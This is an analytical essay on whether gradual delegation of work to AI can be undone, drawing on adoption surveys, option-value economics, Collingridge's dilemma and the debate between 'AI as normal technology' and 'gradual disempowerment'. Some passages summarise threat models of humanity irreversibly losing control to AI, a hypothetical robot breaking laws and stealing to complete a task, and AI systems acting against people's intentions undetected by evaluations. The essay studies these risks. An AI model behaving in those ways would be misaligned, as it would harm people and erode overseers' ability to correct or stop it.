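# Can Gradual Delegation to AI Be Reversed? Lock-in and Its Historical Analogues

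## Delegation to AI and the dispute over undoing it

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do tasks or make decisions that people used to handle. Examples include a bank letting software score loan applications and a software company letting a model write its code. Automated systems were already recommending products, trading shares and planning deliveries before the present wave of AI, but language models, which people instruct in ordinary sentences, have widened the range of tasks that an organisation can hand over. They have also intensified a dispute about whether people could take those tasks back if the results turned out badly.

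### Degrees of delegation

Delegation to AI comes in degrees, as lending shows. At the lowest degree, the system only advises. It gives a loan officer a score, and the officer reads the file and decides. At the next, the system prepares an action for a person to approve, such as drafting an acceptance or refusal that the officer must sign before it reaches the customer. Under monitoring, the system acts first, and people check samples, dashboards or alarms and step in when something looks wrong. At the highest degree, the system acts and nobody reviews individual decisions, though someone at the bank may still read a quarterly report on bad loans.

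As the bank delegates more to AI, people can stop its mistakes only at a later point. When the AI only advises, the officer can reject a mistaken recommendation before making a decision. When the officer must approve the AI's decisions, the officer can still catch a mistake before the customer hears of it, but under monitoring the officer can catch it only afterwards. If nobody reviews the decisions, the bank learns of a mistake when the losses arrive or a refused customer complains.

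The degree of delegation on paper may differ from the degree in practice. An officer who signs several hundred drafts a day formally approves them, but the bank is in effect operating without review. Often nobody has set the degree at all. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for US small businesses, and about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

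Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its own staff moved through these degrees in *When AI builds itself* (2026). Until 2023 they wrote their own code. Then they began asking chatbots for short snippets and pasting them into a text editor, so the chatbots were giving advice. From 2025 they used agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out work in many steps, which could write and edit whole files. By mid-2026 the agents could run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

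A single team can delegate some tasks to AI more fully than others. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Katelyn Lesse, who leads Anthropic's platform engineering team, said in October 2026 that Claude writes all of her team's code. Her engineers still design the systems and check the results. Anthropic already lets agents repair tests (the small programs that check whether other code works) without human intervention, but its engineering managers remain very cautious about letting agents change the codebase directly. Knowing that a firm uses AI therefore reveals little about how much it delegates, which has to be assessed task by task.

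### Correction and revocation

Suppose a bank finds that its credit model rejects too many sound applicants from one district. The bank can adjust the model's data or threshold, test the result and put the model back into use. This is correction, which changes how the system does the task but leaves the task with the system. The bank can instead switch the model off and have loan officers judge applications again. This is revocation, which returns the task to people.

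Correcting the model and revoking the delegation can both respond to the same fault, but they have different requirements. To correct the model, the bank needs someone who notices the fault and someone with the skill and authority to change the software. To revoke the delegation, it needs enough loan officers who can evaluate a loan file, and customers who will wait days for an answer they used to get in seconds. A bank might retune its model every year for twenty years, fixing every fault it found, and end up with no employees who could evaluate loans without it.

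As a middle course, the bank could leave the scoring to the software but require an officer's signature on every refusal. This would reduce the delegation by a degree, since the bank would take back the decision but leave the preparation to the system. Such a partial revocation costs less than a full return to loan officers, but it works only if the officers know enough to disagree with the score. When someone says of an automated system that "we can always fix it later", it helps to ask which of these changes they mean.

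### How far delegation has gone

The US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use was slightly higher than expected, reaching 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October and 25.0% in the one ending on 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a running table of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

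Changes in the survey question make it harder to read a trend from this series. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions", which is much broader. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) note that break under their own chart of the series. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that an executive order led the Bureau to change the question again on 19 October 2026, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. The second change seems to have mattered less, since the share stood at 24.2% in the first survey with the new words, but two surveys are weak evidence.

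The larger difficulty is that a "yes" covers very different uses. A shop whose owner once asked a chatbot to polish an advertisement counts the same as an insurer that lets software settle claims. From November 2025 to January 2026, Census Bureau economists asked extra questions about how firms used AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Two thirds of users used it only to augment workers' tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Most of the AI use that the survey counts is therefore probably at the level of advice.

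Estimates of AI use also depend on who is surveyed and how firms are counted. The Census figure counts all firms equally, whatever their size. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%, and by October about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI, on Willison's six-survey average. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Bureau's 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom said they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms used AI. Yet the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over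 the previous three years.

Only a few surveys come close to measuring delegation itself. The Tribune reported that 86% of the small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. A second Tribune article, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), reported that 18% of the users worked with agents, while 86% used stand-alone chatbots. These businesses had all been through a Goldman Sachs programme and may well differ from the average small firm, but the gap between use and full integration is too wide for the sample alone to explain.

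Delegation has gone much further in software development. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a later filing to sell shares to the public, the company put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase in September 2026 at more than 90%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026).

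Anthropic reported these figures about a product it sells. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing or state how much of the generated code is used without human editing, and that it concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The May figure refers to merged code and the September figure to contributions, so part of the rise from 80% to 90% may come from the change in measure.

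Even taken at face value, the 90% figure covers only the writing of code. Anthropic's engineers choose the goals, direct the work and review it. In September the company gave a much lower figure for AI research and development as a whole, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In an amended version of the filing, Anthropic also said it does not foresee being able to safely let Claude design and build successive generations of its most advanced models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding (Infobae, *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic*, 2026).

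### What "gradual" means

In this dispute, gradual change means change that takes years or decades, during which governments, courts, firms and markets go on working and no AI system seizes control. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI deals instead with an abrupt event, in which machines outmanoeuvre people after a jump in ability or a coordinated betrayal. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors ask what could happen if AI improves only by increments and no such event occurs.

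Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, use the idea a little differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and the adoption and spread of those products through society, each of which moves at its own pace. A laboratory may improve a model within months while hospitals take many years to rearrange their work around it. They expect adoption and spread to take decades, and in a later guide on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that this holds even if the models keep improving fast.

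A process that is gradual for a country can be abrupt for some of its people. The share of US firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points between November 2025 and early October 2026. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, by the company's own count, rose from almost nothing to more than four fifths in about fifteen months. A gradual process also doesn't need anyone in charge of it. The national figure is the sum of many separate decisions, few of them made with the total in mind.

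The dispute over reversal is about what follows if AI spreads this slowly. Whether it will is also disputed. Anthropic, for example, warns that AI systems able to build their own successors could arrive before most institutions are ready.

### Two claims about slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow change leaves time to correct mistakes. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this will require neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. In their view, benefits and harms come when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so individuals, organisations and lawmakers get many chances to shape the result. Regulators can step in when people start using AI for highly consequential decisions, as they have with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. In their later guide,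 they write that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that institutions will have to react nimbly to unforeseen effects.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual change can end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system rebels. In their account, people would hand over one function after another because AI was more competitive. Societal systems, which have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour and thought, would depend on them less and less. Humanity could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and possibly extinct. The researchers call this a substantial risk and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

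Someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's whole timetable and still share the fear of Kulveit and colleagues, because the two sides disagree about what the extra decades would do. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, institutions use that time to learn and end up better able to act, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' view, people gradually lose the influence they would need to act. The two sides also have somewhat different kinds of undoing in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe chances to correct how people use AI, while the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe includes the ability to take functions back. A society could quite possibly keep correcting its automated systems fairly successfully long after it had lost the means to do without them.

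## What makes a change irreversible

When people call a change irreversible, they may mean that nobody could physically undo it, that undoing it would take too much money or effort, that the people with the power to undo it refuse, or that undoing it would leave serious effects behind. Evidence for one of these claims about delegation to AI is not evidence for the others, and each problem would need a different remedy.

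### Four kinds of irreversibility

Extinction is the usual example of a change that nobody can physically undo, but even whether extinction can be undone depends on the available technology and how close a copy people would accept. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes "many gradations of irreversibility". A forest can grow back on abandoned farmland and look much like the old one, though its ecology will differ, and scientists may one day re-create extinct species. Delegation is rarely irreversible in this physical sense, because people once did the task and others could in principle learn to do it.

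When a railway company lifts its track and sells the land, the change is possible to reverse but expensive. Engineers still know how to build railways, but houses may now stand on the route, and the former passengers have bought cars. Whether rebuilding the line is too expensive depends on who would pay and why. A town council could never afford it, while a national government might do it during a fuel crisis.

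Repealing a tax exemption for one industry costs almost nothing. Parliament could do it with a single vote, and the treasury would gain money. The exemption may still last for decades, because the industry fights for it and each of the other taxpayers loses too little to fight back. The votes a government would lose by repealing it are a different kind of obstacle from the expense of rebuilding the railway, because an election can bring in a government that owes the industry nothing, but any government would still have to rebuild the track.

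Suppose a court convicts a shopkeeper of theft because an accounting program reported missing money, and the program turns out to be faulty. An appeal court can quash the conviction and the state can pay compensation, perhaps with everyone in agreement, but the shopkeeper does not get back the years in prison or the business that failed. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes such losses as ones where nothing can restore the earlier state, or where whatever people can do is not enough. Since every event leaves some trace, the category needs a threshold.

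In the shopkeeper's case, the delegation was easy to undo, because the court could stop accepting the program's reports the next day. A fully reversible delegation can therefore do permanent harm. Other delegations are unlikely to be reversed but do little harm. Few people mind that machines replaced the operators who once connected telephone calls by hand, and hardly anyone would pay to bring the operators back.

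Most of the dispute about AI concerns obstacles like those in the railway and tax exemption examples. A delegation is practically irreversible when people could undo it in principle, but nobody able to order this would accept the resulting loss, whether of money, time or an election. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a similar "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take investments too large and sustained for institutions to rationally choose. The paper argues that this threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated and which of their layers have lost capacity, but leaves open where it lies in any real system.

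*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test for the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People must have lost their influence over the decisions that matter and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not meet this test. A practically irreversible delegation can also fall short, because the downsides of reversing it may shrink or someone willing to accept them may come to power.

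### Who returns, and to what

A bank that has replaced its loan officers with AI can hire new ones from its rivals. If every bank in the country tries this in the same year, they will compete for the same few people, and most will have to train beginners. So when one firm rehires staff it had replaced, that doesn't show that a whole industry could do the same.

A bank that goes back to human officers on its own may lose customers to faster rivals. A law that binds every bank removes that disadvantage, but reversal across a whole society needs many more skilled people and much more agreement. An example of a single user reversing delegation is therefore weak evidence about whether a society could, and vice versa.

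Whether a change can be reversed also depends on what the user wants to return to. If a bank replaces its loan officers with credit-scoring software and later changes software suppliers, it still has no loan officers. Economists say users are locked in when they stay with an option because switching costs too much. A bank may be free to leave any supplier but still be locked in to automated lending. Rules that make it easier to change suppliers may even deepen the lock-in to automated lending, since a bank that can easily leave its supplier has less reason to keep loan officers in reserve.

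### The value of waiting

Someone who is unsure about a change they cannot undo has a reason to wait, even if they don't mind taking risks. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out this argument in 1974. In the OECD chapter's version, a landowner can clear a forest for farming or preserve it, and knows the value of the crops but not of the forest. Clearing the forest is permanent, while preserving it lets the landowner decide again later, when more may be known about its value. An analyst who compares only "clear it now" with "preserve it forever" undervalues preservation by leaving out the option to preserve the forest for now and decide later.

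The same argument applies to a bank considering handing its loan decisions to software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank gains 3 this year if it delegates. Next year it either gains another 10 or loses 8, with equal chance, depending on how well the software performs. If loan officers keep the task, the bank neither gains nor loses.

- If the bank can take the task back free of charge, it keeps the software in the good case and drops it in the bad one. Delegating now is worth 3 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 8.
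- If the bank cannot take the task back, it has to live with the bad case. Delegating now is worth 3 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 4.
- If the bank waits a year and finds out which case holds, it gives up the 3 and delegates only in the good case. Waiting is worth ½ × 10 = 5.

So the bank should delegate now if it can reverse the decision and wait if it can't. If it compared only delegating irreversibly now, worth 4, with never delegating, worth 0, it would choose to delegate. Waiting is worth 1 more than the better of these two commitments, and this difference is the quasi-option value.

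Most real cases lie between a free return and an impossible one, and delegation can be a mistake well before it becomes practically irreversible. Let the return cost *c*. In the bad case the bank pays *c* if that is less than 8, and otherwise accepts the loss. For any *c* up to 8, delegating now is worth 8 − *c*/2, which equals the value of waiting when *c* is 6. If the return costs 7, the bank would still choose to return in the bad case, but waiting would have been the better choice.

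The argument depends on the bank learning something while it waits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher (1974) assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. A bank may instead have to use the software to learn how well it handles customers. If so, a bank that waits will know no more next year, and delegating then is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1. Delegating now is worth 4, so it is the better choice even though the bank cannot undo it.

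A trial does better still. Suppose the bank irreversibly delegates a tenth of its loans, and this is enough to show which case holds. It gains 0.3 now. It then gains 10 in the good case, by delegating the rest, and loses 0.8 in the bad one, for an expected total of 4.9. This is nearly as much as waiting would be worth if the information arrived by itself. But the trial works only if a tenth of the loans reveals the same faults as all of them would, and some faults may appear only when every bank uses similar software.

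Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where acting early may commit money that cannot be recovered, but acting late allows irreversible warming. Similarly, if a hospital waits a year to adopt a diagnostic system that turns out to work, some patients the system would have saved will have died.

In the laboratory, people seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reported strong support for Henry's result that people who expect to learn more before their next choice take a less irreversible position now. Much less is known about the size of the effect outside the laboratory, where the OECD chapter found only a handful of estimates. In a study of Costa Rican forests, the value of waiting justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation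 questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the cost of giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what respondents would on average pay for the improvement. Neither study involved automation, so the value of waiting before delegating to AI remains a guess.

Leaving the calculation to each bank creates a further problem, because a bank's cost of reversing delegation depends on how many trained officers other banks still employ. A bank may correctly judge that it could reverse its own delegation, but this may no longer be true once its rivals delegate too.

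### Why firms stay when the reasons have gone

In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit explained why firms that enter a market in good times often stay after conditions worsen. Suppose that entry costs a firm an unrecoverable 100, that interest is 10% a year, and that running the business costs 50 a year. A firm that expected revenue to stay at its present level would enter only if revenue exceeded 60, enough to cover the running costs and the interest on the 100. Once inside, it would leave only if revenue fell below 50, because leaving would not recover the 100. If revenue starts at 55, rises to 65 and falls back to 55, a firm that stayed out at the start will be in the market at the end, even though revenue is the same.

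Dixit showed that when firms know prices will keep moving unpredictably, they wait for a price above 60 before entering, since high prices may not last. They also tolerate prices below 50 before leaving, since they would have to pay the entry cost again if prices recovered. In his calculations, even small entry costs kept firms in place over a wide range of prices. He called this hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that persists after its cause has gone.

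A bank might dismiss its loan officers because scoring software is cheaper. If the software company later raises its price until officers would be cheaper again, the bank may still keep the software, because going back would mean recruiting and training people, and the bank might want the software again if the price fell. Its continued use of the software is therefore weak evidence that it would choose the software today if it still had its loan officers.

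A large enough loss, however, will drive Dixit's firms out. His result also implies that a bank that still employs officers should wait for a larger advantage before letting them go, so hysteresis slows delegation as well as its reversal.

### Collingridge's dilemma

People who decide to wait, or to delegate cautiously, need some idea of what could go wrong. The British technology scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this knowledge tends to come too late. His best-known sentence, quoted by the writer Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change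 the technology. Early on they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that the groups that grow up around a technology have an interest in keeping it.

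Collingridge advised people to favour technologies whose mistakes they can discover and fix quickly and cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that in practice this meant keeping several options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and choosing many small units over a few large ones, even if this loses some economies of scale. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". The cost of return is the control cost when the remedy is to give the task back to people.

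Croy objects that corrigibility also costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. An engineer who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have set a budget for monitoring it. Croy also argues that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. He concludes that some of the options under development should be easy to correct, but not all of them need to be.

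The objection is persuasive against Collingridge's advice as a universal rule, and delegation to AI probably fits Croy's middle ground. Lenders have used scoring software long enough to know many of its faults, but they have little experience of agents that run a whole lending business. Timing remains difficult even if the objection is right. Collingridge claimed that early knowledge is too limited to *justify* control, and a moderately reliable forecast may still fail to persuade a government to act against a popular and profitable technology.

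Collingridge also wanted people to make decisions in small steps, an idea he took largely from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Genus and Stirling point out that he expected people to keep scrutinising past decisions and sometimes to reverse deep commitments. His advice therefore differs from the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which one function after another passes to AI. Genus and Stirling also note that small changes can have large cumulative effects. Small steps protect people only as long as each one remains easy to undo, even after later steps.

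### When slowing down helps

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when a slower pace would help. Suppose a country's lenders hand their credit decisions to software. Returning the decisions to people would cost $1 billion at the start, and the cost grows by 30% a year as skills fade and as equipment, habits and interests form around the software. Nobody able to order the return would accept a cost above $10 billion. After *t* years the cost in billions of dollars is 1.3 to the power *t*, which reaches 10 after ln 10 / ln 1.3, or about 8.8 years.

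Suppose that the lenders and the government first recognise a serious harm at year 5, when the return would cost 3.7. The window for correction, the time from that recognition until the cost becomes too high, is 3.8 years. They need four years to investigate, agree and act, so they are ready at year 9, almost three months too late, when the cost has reached 10.6.

If the whole process had run 10% more slowly, they would have recognised the harm at year 5.5 and been ready at year 9.5, before the cost reached 10 at year 9.7. Slowing the process lengthens the window but not the four years between recognising the harm and being ready. In this example, a 6% slowdown would have been enough. Doubling the cost people are willing to bear, from 10 to 20, would also have worked, but it would have kept the window open only 2.6 years longer.

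However, slowing down does not help if the harm first becomes visible after the limit has passed, because people then recognise it too late at any speed. Suppose they recognise it only at the stage of delegation that the country reaches in year 10 at the original speed. At half that speed, they recognise it in year 20, but the limit passed in year 17.6.

| Case | Harm recognised | Ready to act | Window closes | In time? |
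|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 8.8 | No |
| Half the pace | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 17.6 | Yes |
| Original pace, harm visible late | Year 10 | Year 14 | Year 8.8 | No |
| Half the pace, harm visible late | Year 20 | Year 24 | Year 17.6 | No |
| Half the pace, response also half as fast | Year 10 | Year 18 | Year 17.6 | No |

The last row concerns how long a government takes to respond. Slowing down helped only because this response time stayed at four years. A government under less pressure may take longer over its inquiries, and if its response slows in proportion to everything else, it will be late however slow the change is. Slow change therefore leaves time to act only if institutions' response time doesn't depend on the speed of change.

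The late-harm cases assume that people learn about the harm only from the progress of delegation itself. Sometimes they learn from other sources, such as research or a country that delegated earlier. If such evidence arrives in year 10 regardless of the pace at home, halving that pace keeps the window open until year 17.6. This leaves time to act even where the harm would have become visible at home too late.

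The model's smooth curve may also be too optimistic. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who rely on AI, in which human capability can fall abruptly once AI performance passes a critical threshold, and people who have lost almost all of a skill recover it at a negligible rate. If the cost of return behaves like that, it could stay below the limit for years and then jump past it, with little warning even for a government that tracked it carefully.

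## The argument that slow change can be corrected

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how organisations adopt new technology. Before writing their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used.

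Where safety matters less, they expect habits and organisation to determine how quickly AI is adopted. Their example is the electric motor, which brought factories little gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

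### How people are supposed to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must perform reliably on less critical tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

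They also think poorly controlled AI is bad business. Waymo deployed its self-driving cars conservatively and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes, though the sample is small. They concede that nobody yet knows how much Tesla's attitude to safety will hurt its business.

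Firms will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end, which makes its work harder to see and control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting risks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", but they don't expect market pressure alone to be enough. When companies can push the cost of accidents onto others, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers once did, they compete by cutting safety until regulation makes them pay.

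They also do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect such approval to become rubber-stamping, or products that require it to lose out to less safe ones that don't. They prefer methods between approving every action and fully trusting the model. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and operators can monitor it and intervene when it behaves unusually. Engineers can limit its access to data and tools, make its actions reversible, and add circuit breakers that stop it at a safety threshold. For example, a bank's software might stop refusing loans automatically if refusals in one district doubled in a week. Most of these methods help people correct a system, and some also make revocation easier. A bank that sends unusual files to loan officers keeps a few officers in practice, for instance, while a bank whose software falls back on a fixed rule needs no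 officers.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments build resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They want early-warning systems, more technical experts in government, protection for whistleblowers, and competition among AI suppliers. They oppose relying on nonproliferation, the restriction of powerful AI to a few companies or states, because one leak or technical breakthrough could defeat it. A resilient society, in the definition they borrow, adapts to change while preserving its core functions. It need not return to its earlier state, so their strategy doesn't depend on all gradual changes being reversible, and they don't claim that all of them are.

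They also expect serious harm. They list entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They consider these risks unlikely to be existential but "still extremely serious".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related case for releasing AI in stages in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the harms of continuous deployment outweighed the benefits. However, a company that releases models in stages controls only its own pace. In their later guide, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each new capability now reaches users at once. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s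 had years to get used to it while prices fell, whereas AI users have to decide about each new feature as soon as they hear of it.

### Five premises

Narayanan and Kapoor present a worldview, not a formal proof, and much of what they describe is correction. To conclude that people could also take back a gradual delegation that turned out badly, one would need five premises:

1. The harm shows early, while people still have time to respond.
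2. People can trace the harm to the delegation.
3. Institutions act within the window for correction.
4. The human alternative is still affordable.
5. Those able to order a return want to.

Correction needs only the first three, while revocation needs all five.

### Adoption in 2026

Delegation to AI is easier to correct if AI spreads slowly, and the evidence of 2026 mostly suggests that it does across the economy as a whole. Only about a quarter of US firms told the Census Bureau in the autumn that they used AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor note that the writer Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI's effects on jobs are slow, though he is much more worried than they are about its dangers. He pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs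 that seemed vulnerable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that AI will spread more slowly and messily than the industry assumes, according to Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning* (2026).

Anthropic's figures on its own code suggest that software development is the clearest exception to slow adoption. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but that the rate of adoption should still be tracked because regulators might otherwise intervene too late. Whether writing code is consequential depends on what the code runs. A bank that has never used AI may buy its payment system from a company whose AI agents wrote it, so rapid delegation in software can reach industries that adopt AI slowly.

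AI companies are also working to remove the barriers. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic has launched a joint venture called Ode that places its engineers in non-technology companies. The columnist agrees that mainstream adoption is slow, but expects that a few banks with much better chatbots would put pressure on the rest.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* about AI companies automating their own research, rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The two sides still agree on a good deal in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both think AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept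 that their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys such systems within the next decade.

Until then, both sides expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the infrastructure and workflows to use them. This preparation slows adoption, but it is also much of what a firm would have to undo to return to its old way of working, so even slow adoption can be hard to reverse.

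### Harm shows early

Gradual adoption is supposed to expose faults before people depend on a system, and early users do find faults that developers miss. Microsoft's first Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected people to have. The failure did little harm because nobody yet relied on the chatbot for anything important.

The process is less reliable when a system seems to have passed its tests. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its training variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and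 Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals adopt complex models slowly, and they expect auditors to get better at catching such errors. Their reply is fair for sepsis, where a missed patient soon becomes visibly ill.

Other harms appear only when many people use a system. If every bank builds on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it everywhere, and a trial at one bank would not reveal this. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also admit that some harmful effects of AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers. In the joint statement for Asterisk, they agreed that AI systems will keep acting against people's intentions in ways that evaluations often miss. They recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned and giving none of them autonomous control of critical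 systems. This is sensible advice, but firms and governments would have to choose to follow it, whereas the natural check was supposed to restrain them whether or not they chose restraint.

A harm can also stay hidden because performance improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's software decides 10,000 loans a year and gets 100 of them, or 1%, wrong. An officer who checks 200 decisions a month finds about two mistakes. Later the software decides a million loans a year and gets 0.05% wrong. The officer now finds about one mistake every ten months, and the bank may reasonably conclude that the checks are a waste of money. Yet the software is making 500 mistakes a year, five times as many as before.

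Some mistakes would not show up in the bank's records. The bank learns which borrowers fail to repay, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. If the software wrongly refuses thousands of sound applicants while avoiding bad loans, losses fall and the bank sees only an improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that auditors can look for such mistakes. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its software rejects and see how many repay. It could also use AI to search for errors, since Narayanan and Kapoor think even unreliable AI is very helpful for this. Either method could work, but the bank would have to pay for it while seeing no sign of a problem in its figures. The premise that harm shows early therefore holds better for accidents than for small errors spread over many people.

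Even when a company discovers a harm early, others may not hear of it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the European Union's duty to report AI incidents has key limitations. The paper illustrates the risk of underreporting with a May 2026 incident involving the software-sharing service RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only later.

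### People can trace the harm to the delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare transport, where companies have had to answer for harm, with social media, where they largely have not. An injury caused by a self-driving car is fairly easy to link to a fault in the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and critics blame these feeds for many social ills. But it is very hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

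They add that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards, and that in the early decades of the car people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. So blame is easy to assign in transport partly because of institutions that people built. This supports their hope that governments can make AI's harms easier to trace by gathering evidence early and requiring companies to be transparent. It also suggests the work could take decades.

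Some harms from automated lending may be easier to trace than others. An applicant who receives an unfair refusal knows which bank sent it. But if small shops in a district slowly disappear, the cause might be the bank's software, high interest rates or online competition. Gradual delegation helps because researchers can compare districts where banks have switched to software with districts where they have not. They lose that comparison once every bank has switched, so a government that waits until the harm is widespread may find it much harder to establish the cause.

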